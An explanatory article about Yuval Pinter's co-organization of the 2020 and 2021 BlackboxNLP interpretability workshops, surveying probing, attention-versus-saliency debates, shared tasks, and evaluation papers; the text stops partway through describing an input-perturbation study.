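# Yuval Pinter and the BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting neural networks, 2020–2021

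## What BlackboxNLP is and what Yuval Pinter did for it

BlackboxNLP is a yearly workshop in natural language processing (NLP), the building of computer systems that handle human language. It focuses on what neural networks for language have learned and how they compute it. Yuval Pinter, who works in NLP, co-organized the third edition in 2020 with five colleagues and the fourth in 2021 with six. Pinter also co-edited the proceedings of both editions and co-signed both introductions. How the organizers divided the work is mostly unknown.

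A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training sets those values by repeatedly correcting the network's outputs on examples, so no one writes the rules it follows. A network can therefore translate a sentence well even though the people who built it cannot explain how. The "black box" in the workshop's name refers to such a network. Interpretability is the study of what a network represents and how it reaches its outputs.

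### The first workshop

The first BlackboxNLP workshop took place in October 2018 at Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), one of the field's main conferences. Its three organizers, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, reviewed it in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019). They counted 75 submissions and more than 600 conference attendees who had signed up. They wrote that neural networks had made language systems more accurate but usually harder to understand.

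The organizers hoped for help from machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience. The choice makes sense because psychologists and neuroscientists have long studied how the brain processes language without being able to look up how it works. Several of the 2018 papers borrowed experiments that psycholinguists had designed for people, and Leila Wehbe gave an invited talk on using neural network models to study language in the human brain. There were fewer neuroscientists, and the organizers wrote that they would welcome more.

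### The methods, on one example

Much of the early work used one rule of English grammar, subject-verb agreement. A language model predicts the next word from the words so far. In the sentence "The letters from the lawyer are late", it has to give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "lawyer". The nearest noun is singular, so a model that reliably chooses "are" must somehow keep track of "letters".

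The most direct approach is to give the model many sentences of this kind and check how often it assigns the correct verb form the higher probability. At the 2018 workshop, Ravfogel and colleagues reported a version of this test in Basque, on which their networks did substantially worse than earlier networks had done in English. Alishahi and colleagues thought it possible that popular network designs suit English better than other languages, though they allowed for other causes. Such tests show what a model can do, but not where in the network the information about "letters" sits or whether the model has a general rule at all.

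Probing examines the lists of numbers, called representations or activations, that a network computes at each word as it processes a sentence. To probe for agreement, a researcher collects the representations at "lawyer" and at the same point in thousands of similar sentences, and labels each one as having a singular or plural subject. The researcher then trains a small separate model, called a probe or diagnostic classifier, to predict the label from the representation. If the probe does well on sentences that weren't in its training data, researchers usually infer that the representation encodes the subject's grammatical number. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues won the 2018 best paper award for a study of this kind, which traced how, when and where a language model encoded grammatical number. Giulianelli and one of those colleagues, Dieuwke Hupkes, later organized the workshop alongside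 Pinter.

The inference is weaker than it looks. Zhang and Bowman, also in 2018, probed long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which take in a sequence one item at a time and update a running state. They tested for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and for finer grammatical tags that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The probes also did quite well on untrained networks with random values. Their explanation was that a random network still retains the identity of nearby words, and the probe can learn the grammar from that.

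They did not run this test on agreement, but the same thing could happen there. Suppose a random network passes on a scrambled trace of the word "letters". A probe with enough training examples can learn that this trace goes with the answer "plural" and score well, although the network has learned nothing about number. Alishahi and colleagues drew the general lesson that a successful probe does not prove that a model has learned syntax, because the probe itself may have learned the task. A probe's score means little without at least a comparison against an untrained network. Even a convincing score would not show that the network ever uses the information present in its representation.

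Causal intervention addresses that second gap. The researcher changes a representation while the network is running and checks whether the output changes as predicted. In the example, one would shift the representation at "lawyer" from "plural subject" towards "singular subject" and see whether the model now gives "is" the higher probability. Giulianelli and colleagues did something close to this. When their probe got the number wrong, they adjusted the network's internal state in the direction that would have made the probe more likely to be right, and the network's performance as a language model improved. This is better evidence than probe accuracy alone, because changing information the network doesn't use should have no such effect.

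Feature attribution, also called saliency, measures how much each part of the input contributed to a particular output. One can delete each word in turn, or slightly alter the numbers that represent it, and measure how much the probability of "are" changes. If the model handles the sentence properly, "letters" should get a high score. Verwimp and colleagues used the second variant in 2018 to measure how long an LSTM language model retains information about a word, and found traces up to 30 steps later.

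In the Transformer, a network design that was still new in 2018, the representation at each position is a weighted mixture of information from other positions. The model computes these attention weights itself, so a researcher can look up how much weight the position of "lawyer" gives to "letters". Mareček and Rosa tried to rebuild whole grammatical trees from the weights in a translation model. They often recovered noun phrases and short verb phrases, but recovered anything larger much less often. Before joining the organizers, Pinter had published with Sarah Wiegreffe on a separate question, whether attention weights explain a model's decision.

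Two groups trained networks on artificial languages made of matching brackets, where the correct rule is known exactly. The networks handled short strings but did poorly on strings longer than those in their training data. Other contributors redesigned networks to make their workings easier to follow, for instance by having them build an explicit tree.

Alishahi and colleagues were struck that nobody agreed on how to judge the many available techniques. Many researchers had only checked whether their results looked sensible. Some had asked people to rate explanations, but an explanation can seem reasonable to a person even when the model decided on other grounds. Researchers now use the term "faithfulness" for how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. The 2018 organizers called evaluation a major challenge for the immediate future, and asked for common datasets and for tasks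 that several teams could attempt together. Both requests bear on the editions that Pinter helped to run.

### Pinter before 2020

According to his Ben-Gurion University staff page, Yuval Pinter earned a first degree in computer science and mathematics and a master's in linguistics, both from Tel Aviv University, then worked as a computational linguist at Ginger Software and a research engineer at Yahoo Labs. He then did a doctorate at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) under Jacob Eisenstein.

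Before BlackboxNLP, Pinter co-organized LiveQA, a question-answering competition at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), in all three years it ran, 2015 to 2017, according to the organizer biographies on the website of BlackboxNLP (2020). Pinter was also publicity and social media co-chair of NAACL 2019, the field's North American conference, according to the same biographies. The work on LiveQA included administering the real-time challenge, according to the biography on the site of BlackboxNLP's *Analyzing and interpreting neural networks for NLP* (2021).

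Pinter's link to BlackboxNLP began with a paper at the second workshop, in 2019. *Character Eyes* (Pinter, Marone and Eisenstein, 2019) studied networks that process words letter by letter and then assign them parts of speech. At the first workshop, Kementchedjhieva and Lopez had inspected a network of this general type and found a single unit (one of the numbers in the network's running state) that recognized the ends of words and of word parts. Pinter and colleagues wanted a measure that would find informative units automatically in many languages.

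Pinter and colleagues trained taggers on 24 languages, eleven of them from outside the Indo-European family, chosen for the different ways they build words. Agglutinative languages such as Turkish string together pieces with clear boundaries. Fusional languages such as Russian merge several grammatical meanings into one ending. Hebrew and Arabic, which the paper classes as introflexive, carry grammatical information through the middle of the word. Isolating languages such as Vietnamese mostly use separate words. Each tagger had 64 units that processed a word's letters forwards and 64 that processed them backwards. The researchers gave the taggers no ready-made information about whole words, so all the information had to come from the letters.

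The measure works as follows. For each frequent word with a clear part of speech, take one unit's activation at every letter, ignore the sign, and average. Divide the range of possible averages into 16 equal bins. Then compute how much the bin *b* tells about the part of speech *t*:

PDI = Σ P(t,b) × [ln P(t,b) − ln P(t) − ln P(b)]

The sum over all combinations of tag and bin is the mutual information between the two, which Pinter and colleagues called the POS-Discrimination Index. A unit that responds the same way to all parts of speech has an index of zero. Adding up the index over all 128 units gives a total for the language.

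Agglutinative languages mostly ranked near the top, including Tamil (71.0), Coptic (58.1) and Hungarian (47.9), while Arabic (12.6) and Hebrew (11.4) were near the bottom. This is roughly what a linguist would expect, because a unit can detect a piece of a word that always looks the same. But the pattern is not consistent. Two fusional languages, Irish and Hindi, ranked second (62.0) and last (8.4), and agglutinative Basque scored only 20.6. Estimates of mutual information also tend to be too high when they are based on few words, so differences in the amount of data may account for part of the ranking.

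Direction seemed to matter too, though the pattern was inconsistent. In English, which uses grammatical suffixes, 80% of the most informative units ran backwards and so met the suffix first. In Coptic, which uses prefixes, 71% ran forwards, but Coptic was the only prefixing language available, as the paper acknowledges. Hebrew and Indonesian both favour suffixes, yet more than 70% of their most informative units ran forwards.

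In a second experiment, Pinter and colleagues retrained the taggers with a different balance between the two directions. The table gives the average accuracy of the balanced taggers and the change, in percentage points, when all 128 units ran in one direction.

| Language type | Balanced (64/64) | All forward | All backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agglutinative | 91.58% | +0.59 | −0.15 |
| Fusional | 94.95% | +0.22 | +0.06 |
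| Introflexive | 95.87% | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| Isolating | 91.15% | −0.14 | −0.13 |

Pinter and colleagues concluded that one-directional networks suit agglutinative languages, but noted that these networks might do better only because they have more connections. Connections within a direction grow with the square of the number of units, so a one-way network has about twice as many as one split evenly between directions (128² = 16,384, against 2 × 64² = 8,192). However, the all-backward networks were just as large and did slightly worse on agglutinative languages, so size cannot be the whole explanation. The gains are small, and they are evidence for forward processing in particular.

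*Character Eyes* shares a limit with probing. The index shows that a unit's activity correlates with a part of speech, but not that the tagger relies on the unit. The second experiment tests a design choice by retraining rather than by intervening in a running network.

### Pinter as organizer, 2020 and 2021

Pinter was still a doctoral student during the 2020 edition. The biography from that year gives Pinter's main interest as how deep learning systems represent words, and lists two 2019 papers on interpreting language networks, one of them at BlackboxNLP. A year later the count was three, and Pinter was about to start as a senior lecturer at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, in Israel. The third is probably a 2020 paper on Pinter's publication list in the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive. In it, Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace used one model to pick out a snippet of a text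 and trained a second to classify the text from the snippet alone. The snippet is a faithful explanation in at least one sense, because it was the classifier's only input. Pinter's GitHub profile dates the doctorate to 2021, so Pinter moved from Georgia Tech to Ben-Gurion during the two years as an organizer.

The proceedings show the same change of affiliation. BlackboxNLP (2020) lists Pinter at Georgia Tech, with Afra Alishahi, Yonatan Belinkov, Grzegorz Chrupała, Dieuwke Hupkes and Hassan Sajjad as fellow organizers. BlackboxNLP (2021) lists Pinter at Ben-Gurion. By then Alishahi and Chrupała, the last of the 2018 founders, had left, and Jasmijn Bastings, Emmanuel Dupoux and Mario Giulianelli had joined. Pinter, Belinkov, Hupkes and Sajjad organized both editions.

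Workshop organizers generally propose the workshop to a host conference, write and circulate a call for papers, recruit reviewers, choose papers and speakers, set the timetable and edit the proceedings. Some editions involve other duties, such as helping to judge competition entries at BlackboxNLP (2025). Neither the proceedings nor the websites of 2020 and 2021 record who did what, and both years list the organizers alphabetically, so the order of names doesn't show how much each contributed. Ben-Gurion's research portal lists the 2021 *Introduction* (Bastings, Belinkov and colleagues, 2021) as a joint editorial by all seven organizers.

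The introductions also reveal little about Pinter's own views. Their account of the workshop's purpose, including the point about giving up understanding for accuracy and the list of four disciplines, follows the founders' wording almost exactly. The one small difference is that the founders had asked what representations and computations networks learn, and by 2020 the question was how to assess what they learn. Nothing connects this change to Pinter in particular.

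On 27 July 2021, nine days before the submission deadline, Pinter posted the final call for papers, *BlackboxNLP 2021 (at EMNLP)*, to the ML-news mailing list. This is one job that carries Pinter's name alone. The text matches the call on the workshop's website apart from details such as the submission link, and it directs questions to the organizers' shared address. The post is evidence that Pinter helped publicize the workshop, which would fit the earlier publicity role at NAACL, but not that Pinter wrote the call or chose its topics.

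Pinter does not appear to have organized the workshop again. Pinter is not listed among the editors of BlackboxNLP (2022), BlackboxNLP (2023) or BlackboxNLP (2024), the organizers and reviewers of BlackboxNLP (2025), or the eight organizers of BlackboxNLP (2026), the ninth edition. The 2022 editors did include Sarah Wiegreffe, Pinter's co-author on attention. Pinter now heads a language-processing laboratory at Ben-Gurion and has published mostly on how systems split words into pieces, and occasionally on interpretability. In 2025 Gal Astrach and Pinter probed Transformers in seven languages for the sound features of words. They found that the networks' representations of single sounds captured local patterns well, such as the devoicing of final consonants in Turkish, while the encoder better captured patterns that span a whole word, such as vowel harmony.

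## The 2020 workshop: a first shared task and the dispute over attention

The third BlackboxNLP workshop, the first that Pinter helped organize, took place online on 20 November 2020 as part of EMNLP. The organizers accepted 31 archival papers, which are peer-reviewed and published in the proceedings, and nine extended abstracts, which are not. The programme also lists 24 posters from Findings of EMNLP, a series for papers that the main conference publishes but does not schedule for presentation.

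The organizers split the day into three blocks to suit participants in every time zone, running from 4 a.m. until almost midnight, Punta Cana (Dominican Republic) time. Presenters gave each talk and poster twice, in different blocks. The six papers chosen for talks got twelve minutes each, and all the speakers in a session took questions at the end.

Eight of the 31 archival papers had "BERT" in the title. BERT is a Transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words and released in 2018. Researchers usually fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Many of the 2018 workshop's studies had been about LSTMs, so the favourite type of model to study had changed within two years.

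BERT was also the subject of Anna Rogers's keynote. According to the "lottery ticket hypothesis", a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that would learn the task about as well by itself. Rogers asked whether the same is true of a network that has already had its general training, and whether the useful parts would reveal how BERT works. The Gradient's *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, an article with the same title as the talk, describes two ways of pruning BERT. Removing the individual values closest to zero left similar subnetworks whatever the task, but removing whole components left quite different ones, and those for related tasks did not consistently overlap more. The second result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find a fixed "grammar part" of BERT by pruning.

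The other two keynotes drew on the study of human language. Roger Levy of MIT tested language models with experiments in the style of psycholinguistics. Models trained on large amounts of text performed impressively, but models with a built-in symbolic component had a clear advantage when training data was scarce. Idan Blank of UCLA cited the finding that the brain handles language largely separately from other high-level thinking, and argued that this should limit expectations of systems trained only on language. Blank also described work in which language models accurately predicted brain responses to sentences, according to the abstract on the BlackboxNLP (2020) website.

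### The shared interpretation mission and diagNNose

The 2020 organizers responded to the founders' request for common tasks with the workshop's first, which they called a "shared interpretation mission". The website linked to separate instructions, but the proceedings do not describe what entrants had to do, or rank or compare the entries. The introduction mentions one paper submitted to the mission, which got a demonstration slot. There may have been other submissions. On this evidence, the mission did not produce a common standard for comparing methods, as the workshop's 2025 shared task did.

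The demonstration paper, Jumelet (2020), presented *diagNNose*, a free software library for analysing the activations of neural networks. Jumelet thanked Dieuwke Hupkes, one of the workshop's organizers, for feedback during its development. The library combines three of the methods from the 2018 workshop, sentence tests, probing and feature attribution, in one interface. It works with both LSTMs and Transformers, so a researcher can run the same analysis on either. It can also train a probe a second time on random labels. If the probe does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence of what the representation encodes.

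Jumelet demonstrated the library on subject-verb agreement, using seven sets of 600 to 900 sentences built from templates. One template produces sentences such as "The women near John remember", where the model has to assign "remember" a higher probability than "remembers". A model that picked at random would be right half the time.

The LSTM processes "The women near John" and predicts the next word, but BERT and the models based on it use the words on both sides of a gap, so for them Jumelet hid the verb and compared the probabilities of the two verb forms there. RoBERTa is a version of BERT with a revised training procedure, and DistilRoBERTa is a smaller model trained to imitate RoBERTa. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for plural subjects followed by a singular noun or name.

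| Example with a plural subject | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilRoBERTa | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The women near John remember | 88.4 | 65.9 | 32.4 | 68.9 |
| The athletes beside the table approve | 96.7 | 90.6 | 85.3 | 92.0 |
| The aunts behind the bike certainly know | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 |

DistilRoBERTa's 32.4% is worse than guessing. With a singular subject, as in "The woman near John remembers", it scored 81.5%. It seems to favour a singular verb after a name whether the subject is singular or plural, and the average of its two scores, 57%, is barely above chance. The models did far better when the distracting noun was "the table" rather than "John", and nearly perfectly when an adverb separated that noun from the verb. A test with only one kind of sentence could have made the same model look either good or bad at agreement.

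The comparison between models is a little rough because the sets of verbs may differ. Transformers use programs called tokenizers, which split some words into pieces and differ between models. Jumelet left out verbs if either form was split, because the probabilities would not be comparable.

To find out what went wrong, Jumelet used feature attribution on DistilRoBERTa with a sentence of the form "The athletes above Barbara approve". A model gives every candidate word a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The wrong form, "approves", got a logit of 0.077 and the right one, "approve", got −1.929. The ratio of two probabilities is *e* raised to the difference between their logits, so the model gave the wrong form about 7.4 times the probability of the right one (*e* to the power 2.006).

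The library divides each logit into contributions from the words, the punctuation, the markers at either end of the sentence and the network's fixed values. The nine contributions to "approve" add up to its logit, −1.93, as they should. Jumelet concluded that the network failed because "athletes" contributed too little to outweigh the rest. He took the correct total as grounds for some confidence that the explanation is faithful. This is weak evidence, because infinitely many other sets of nine contributions would have the same total. The attribution shows where the failure arose only if the method's way of dividing the logit matches the network's computation, and the dispute over attention centred on the same problem.

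### Do attention weights explain a decision?

Attention weights are appealing as an explanation because the model already computes them. If a network classifies a film review as positive and gives the word "superb" most of the weight, it is natural to conclude that the network based its decision on that word. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace (2019) tested whether that conclusion is justified.

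Most of their networks had the same three parts. An LSTM read the text in both directions and produced a representation *h* for each word. An attention layer gave each word a weight *α*, with the weights summing to 1, and computed the weighted average Σ *αh*. A final layer turned that average into an answer. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital records.

If attention identifies the important words, its weights should roughly agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with scores from deleting words and from slightly altering the numbers that represent them (gradients), and found generally weak agreement.

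Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the trained network alone. Shuffling the weights among the words often made little difference to the answer. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but kept the output almost the same. For text classification, they let the probabilities shift by no more than 0.01 in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes). They found such weights for many texts. For example, a network could have put its weight on "the" instead of "superb" and still have called the review positive. Jain and Wallace concluded that a chart of attention weights should not be presented as the reason for a decision.

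One reason for the result is that an LSTM's representation of a word also carries information about its neighbours. The representation at "acting" in "the acting was superb" may already contain the positive sentiment of "superb", in which case moving attention weight from one word to the other changes the answer little. This supports their warning about reading weights as scores for words. It also means that an unchanged answer doesn't show that the network ignored "superb".

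Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They mainly objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that produces them. A trained network computes these weights from the text, using parameters it learned together with the rest of the network. Picking new weights separately for each text gives the experimenter a great deal of freedom, and might result in weights that no actual model would produce. They also pointed out that a decision can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second does not refute the first.

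They proposed four tests. The simplest replaces the learned weights with equal ones and retrains the network. If the network does just as well, attention contributed little on that task and there is little to explain. On a set of news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1) was about 0.96 with either set of weights. On hospital records concerning diabetes, it fell from about 0.78 to 0.71 with equal weights. Some of Jain and Wallace's evidence thus came from tasks where attention hardly mattered.

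Next they trained the same network several times from different random starting values to see how much attention weights normally vary. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether an alternative set of weights is unusually far from the original.

Another test gives the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. Because this network can't pass information between words, the weights should help it only if they are informative. On the IMDb film reviews, it scored about 0.91 with weights from the original LSTM, compared with 0.89 when it learned its own, so the LSTM's weights evidently contained information about which words matter.

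Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter let the opposition play by stricter rules. They trained an entire second network to give the same answers as the original with different attention weights, by minimizing

difference in answers − λ × difference in attention

where λ sets how much the second goal counts. This produces one working model rather than a separate set of weights for each text. They did find models of this kind, but the weights were usually poor guides for the simple network, which scored only about 0.70 with them on IMDb. The alternatives existed, in other words, but they weren't equally good accounts of which words mattered.

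This is a strong reply to the claim that attention weights are arbitrary, but a weaker defence of attention as explanation. Weights that help a second network must contain some information about the text, but the first network may still have reached its answer in another way. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not claim to have disproved this. They concluded that the earlier experiments had not ruled out attention as explanation, and that whether it counts as one depends on the task and on what one means by an explanation.

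### The case for saliency methods

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, presented at the workshop, Bastings and Filippova (2020) questioned why researchers were having this argument at all. They observed that people who use attention as an explanation often don't say what the explanation is for. They thought the purpose was usually to find the words that mattered most to a prediction, and that the implied user was a model developer. Saliency methods exist for that purpose. Attention also supplies one number per word, but they considered this a coincidence and no reason to prefer it.

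Bastings and Filippova argued that an attention weight describes one step in the middle of the computation. By then the representations may have mixed information from many words, and later layers can still discard or reverse what attention passed on. A gradient or a deletion test measures the effect of the input on the final output, along every path between them. Bastings and Filippova did not object to studying attention in order to understand attention, but they wanted authors to state the goal and the user, and to use saliency when the goal was to rank words.

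The organizers selected this paper for a talk, although it undercut a debate in which Pinter had taken a side. Its argument about what each method measures seems right, and it makes much of the earlier exchange irrelevant to a developer who only wants a ranking. But it assumes that saliency methods measure what they are supposed to, and the best evidence against that assumption was presented about half an hour later in the same session.

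Nobody knows the correct explanation of a trained network's decision, so there is nothing to check an explanation method against. To get around this, Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built LSTMs by hand, setting their values so that they solved simple problems with strings of symbols by a known procedure. One problem was to decide whether a string has more *a*s than *b*s. A network can do this by adding 1 to a running total for each *a* and subtracting 1 for each *b*. A good explanation should then give every *a* a score in favour of "yes" and every *b* a score against it.

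Hao tried five attribution methods. Three use gradients (plain saliency, gradient multiplied by input, and integrated gradients), one deletes parts of the input, and one, layer-wise relevance propagation, assigns relevance backwards through the network. The networks solved their tasks perfectly, but all five methods failed to produce the expected explanations.

Sensible methods can fail here. The string "aaab" has more *a*s than *b*s, and it still does after losing any one letter, so a method that removes letters one at a time and looks for changes in the decision would rate every letter as irrelevant. Gradients can fail because the gates in an LSTM, which control what it keeps and forgets, use a curve that flattens out near 0 and 1. For an input of 10, the gate's value is about 0.99995 and its slope is about 0.00005, so the gradient almost vanishes even if the gate is essential.

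Hand-built networks tend to push their gates to such extremes, and gradients may be more informative in trained networks, so Hao's result doesn't show how often the methods fail in practice. But it does show that a good rationale for a method isn't enough reason to trust its saliency scores. The networks had no attention layer, so the result gives no reason to go back to attention.

Benjamin Cohen-Wang, Yung-Sung Chuang and Aleksander Madry returned to the question with current language models in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025). A Transformer computes many sets of attention weights in parallel, each in a component called a head. Averaging these weights had proved an unreliable way to find which parts of a text influenced an answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead deleted parts of the text, measured the effect on the model's output, and used those measurements to learn how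 much each head's weights should count. Their method performed about as well as approaches that need many deletions for every answer, with much less computation. So attention does contain much of the information an explanation needs, as Wiegreffe and Pinter had argued, but the raw weights alone are a poor explanation, and deletion experiments were needed to extract that information.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

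Another talk in the session raised a different problem for interpretability. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), R. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and workshop co-founder Tal Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

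The 100 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test questions from MNLI, between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of questions designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words, so a model using it would wrongly conclude that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". On questions like this, where the subject and object trade places, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

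Even the best of these figures is modest. The correct answer for every swapped pair is that the second sentence does not follow, so a model could score 100% by always giving that answer. Some of the variation may reflect how readily a model predicts that the second sentence follows when the words match, rather than how well it handles grammar. Either way, a researcher who examined one of these models closely could describe it correctly and be wrong about the other 99. McCoy and colleagues suspected that training can settle on many different solutions that fit the data equally well, and that more consistent results may require networks with stronger built-in preferences.

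In work shown at the poster sessions, Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts took a more direct approach to studying what a model relies on, by intervening on its representations while it ran.

The organizers gave two outstanding paper awards. One went to *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020), according to Hewitt's publication list. Newman and colleagues studied why networks struggle with sequences longer than those in their training data, a problem that had appeared in the bracket experiments of 2018. Networks that generate text usually learn to produce an end marker when they finish. Newman and colleagues trained some networks with this marker and others without it, then made both kinds generate sequences of the correct length.

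The networks trained without the marker did much better. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, they performed well on sequences ten times as long as any in their training data. Differences in the networks' internal states may explain this. Networks trained to predict the end organized their states by position in the sequence, even when position was irrelevant to the task, or got stuck in a group of states once the end marker became the most likely output. Leaving out the marker is not a complete remedy, because in real use the network is not given the correct length of its output.

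## The 2021 workshop: how to tell whether an analysis is valid

The fourth BlackboxNLP workshop took place on 11 November 2021, online and in Punta Cana. It was again part of EMNLP, which that year was one of the first conferences in the field to combine online and in-person attendance. The workshop lasted more than sixteen hours. The first half was entirely online, and the second took place online and on site at the same time. All three invited speakers appeared in both halves.

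The organizers accepted 41 archival papers, ten more than in 2020, and eight extended abstracts. Two more archival papers came through a shared reviewing system, bringing the total in ACL's *Proceedings of the Fourth BlackboxNLP Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks* (2021) to 43. The workshop also included posters for eleven Findings papers. No shared task appears in the call, the introduction or the programme, so the shared interpretation mission of 2020 is the only one documented in Pinter's two years.

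Willem Zuidema of the University of Amsterdam, one of the invited speakers, had worked on probing since 2016. Ana Marasović of the Allen Institute for AI was developing models that produce readable explanations of their decisions, and Sara Hooker of Google Brain worked on interpretability, fairness and making models smaller, according to the workshop's website.

The three new organizers were Jasmijn Bastings, who had co-written the 2020 paper recommending saliency methods over attention; Emmanuel Dupoux, who led a team in Paris that studied how infants learn language; and Mario Giulianelli, a doctoral student in Amsterdam. The former organizers Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała returned as authors. With two colleagues, they compared four ways of measuring what networks for spoken language represent and found that the results could be inconsistent.

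The shared reviewing system was ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which the workshop used for the first time. Traditionally, each conference recruits its own reviewers, so a rejected paper is reviewed again by new people at the next conference. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) began ARR as an experiment in May 2021 to reduce this repeated work. According to ACL's description in the call for papers, authors submit to a common pool with a monthly deadline and may revise and resubmit. They then send the paper and its reviews to a conference or workshop, which decides whether to accept it.

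BlackboxNLP took such papers until 27 August, three weeks after its regular deadline, and otherwise did its own reviewing. In a 2022 document on the future of reviewing, ACL recommended the same arrangement for workshops, partly because people often write workshop papers for a particular community.

### The last topic in the call

The call Pinter posted listed nine topics. Five are ways of studying a network: applying techniques from neuroscience to its representations, testing it on carefully chosen inputs, testing it on simplified or formal languages, decoding information from its representations, and explaining individual predictions. Three are things to build: networks that are easier to interpret, open-source tools, and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a network fail). The ninth, "how do we know that the analysis is valid?", applies to all the others.

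The founders had called evaluation a major challenge in 2018, and in 2021 five of the six papers that the organizers picked for talks were largely about how to evaluate a model or an explanation.

One of them, *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2021), won the best paper award (University of Zurich, *BlackboxNLP 2021 best paper award goes to Jannis Vamvas and Rico Sennrich*). It concerns tests, like those for subject-verb agreement, that make a model choose between two nearly identical sentences. In ordinary use, a translation system generates its own sentence and might never produce either of the two.

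Vamvas and Sennrich checked the method on claims they had good reason to believe were false. One was that English-to-German systems constantly use the vague noun *Ding* ("thing"). They took human translations, replaced a random noun in each with *Ding*, and counted how often a system scored the original higher than the altered version. Large systems did so 99.1% of the time, and smaller "distilled" systems, which learn from a larger system's translations, did so 94.7% of the time. Distilled systems very rarely use *Ding* in their own translations, although the test, taken at face value, suggests that they are somewhat prone to using it.

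When Vamvas and Sennrich built the pairs from machine translations instead, the distilled systems' score rose to 98.7%. These systems had been trained on machine translations, so their scores on human-written sentences poorly predicted what they would generate. The new pairs still revealed a real fault, the omission of whole clauses, on which distilled systems scored 86.3%. But the new pairs may also be easier, because the selection procedure probably removed some unusual cases. Human-written pairs remain useful for testing how a system handles unfamiliar text.

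### Harder tests for probes

Probing can also give false positives, because a probe can learn a task even from the representations of an untrained network. In *Test Harder than You Train*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021) proposed training the probe on easy examples and testing it on hard ones. A probe that has found a general grammatical pattern should still do fairly well, while one that relies on superficial cues should do badly.

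They trained small probes on each of BERT's layers, using 1,000 English sentences. One task was to identify the grammatical relation between two words. In "The letters from the lawyer are late", "The" is the determiner of its neighbour "letters", and "letters" is the subject of "late", five positions further on. Kunz and Kuhlmann used this distance as a measure of difficulty. With *j* and *k* as the positions of the two words, the strictest version was:

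easy: |*j* − *k*| < 2  hard: |*j* − *k*| > 4

The probe trained only on neighbouring words and then had to label pairs at least five positions apart. Distant pairs may be difficult for any probe, so Kunz and Kuhlmann also trained a control on pairs at all distances and tested it on the same distant pairs. The table gives the accuracy in the best layer.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on distant pairs |
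|---|---|
| Neighbouring words only | 46% |
| Words one or two positions apart | 62% |
| All distances | 85% |

The smaller training set explains little of this gap, since halving the ordinary training data lowered performance by at most 1%. Kunz and Kuhlmann concluded that this test gave no evidence that the probe extracts useful linguistic knowledge from BERT. They added that BERT might still contain such knowledge, because the probe could have relied on other features.

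Part of the gap may also have a simpler explanation. Some relations, such as the one between a main clause and a subordinate clause, rarely hold between neighbours, so the easy set may have contained few or no examples from which a probe could learn them.

On the other task, identifying parts of speech, the result depended heavily on how hard examples were defined. When they came from long sentences, the probe was mostly only one or two points behind the control. Kunz and Kuhlmann then defined a hard example as a word in a role other than its most frequent one, such as "book" used as a verb. The probe's accuracy on these words was 23 to 42 points lower than on an ordinary test, compared with 11 to 35 points lower for the control. The probe did very badly in the first layers and considerably better in later ones, which suggests that it relied on the word's identity in the early layers and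 on more general information in the later ones.

They also tried defining hard examples as those on which other probes made the largest errors. This produced low scores, but they recognized that the reasoning was nearly circular.

Passing a well-chosen test of this kind is better evidence than a high score on ordinary data, but a failure is much harder to interpret. Kunz and Kuhlmann compared BERT's later layers with its input layer but did not run the test on an untrained network, which would have shown directly whether the test catches the false positives known since 2018. As with any probe, a pass would also not show whether BERT uses the information.

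### Explanations that change with the wording

Hao had tested saliency methods on hand-built networks, where the right explanation was known. For a trained network, researchers can at least check whether explanations are stable. If two sentences mean nearly the same thing and the model classifies them alike, one might expect their explanations to be similar. In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) searched for pairs like this whose explanations differed.

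They tested two methods, integrated gradients and LIME. Integrated gradients starts from a blank input, moves towards the real text in small steps, and adds up how strongly each word affects the output at each step. LIME changes the text many times, records the model's answer each time, and fits a simple model to those answers. The simple model's weights are the word scores.

One of their examples is the phrase "a sometimes tedious film", from a set of film reviews. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified it as negative with a confidence of 0.98. The search then went as follows:

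1. Delete each word in turn to find the one that matters most to the prediction. Here it was "tedious".
2. Look up as many as 50 words with similar meanings. Discard those with a different part of speech, and those that change the sentence too much by an automatic measure of meaning.
3. Discard any replacement that changes the classification.
4. Compute an explanation for each remaining sentence, and keep the sentence whose explanation differs most from the original. The winner was "exasperating".
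5. Move on to the next most important word, and stop before more than half the words have changed.

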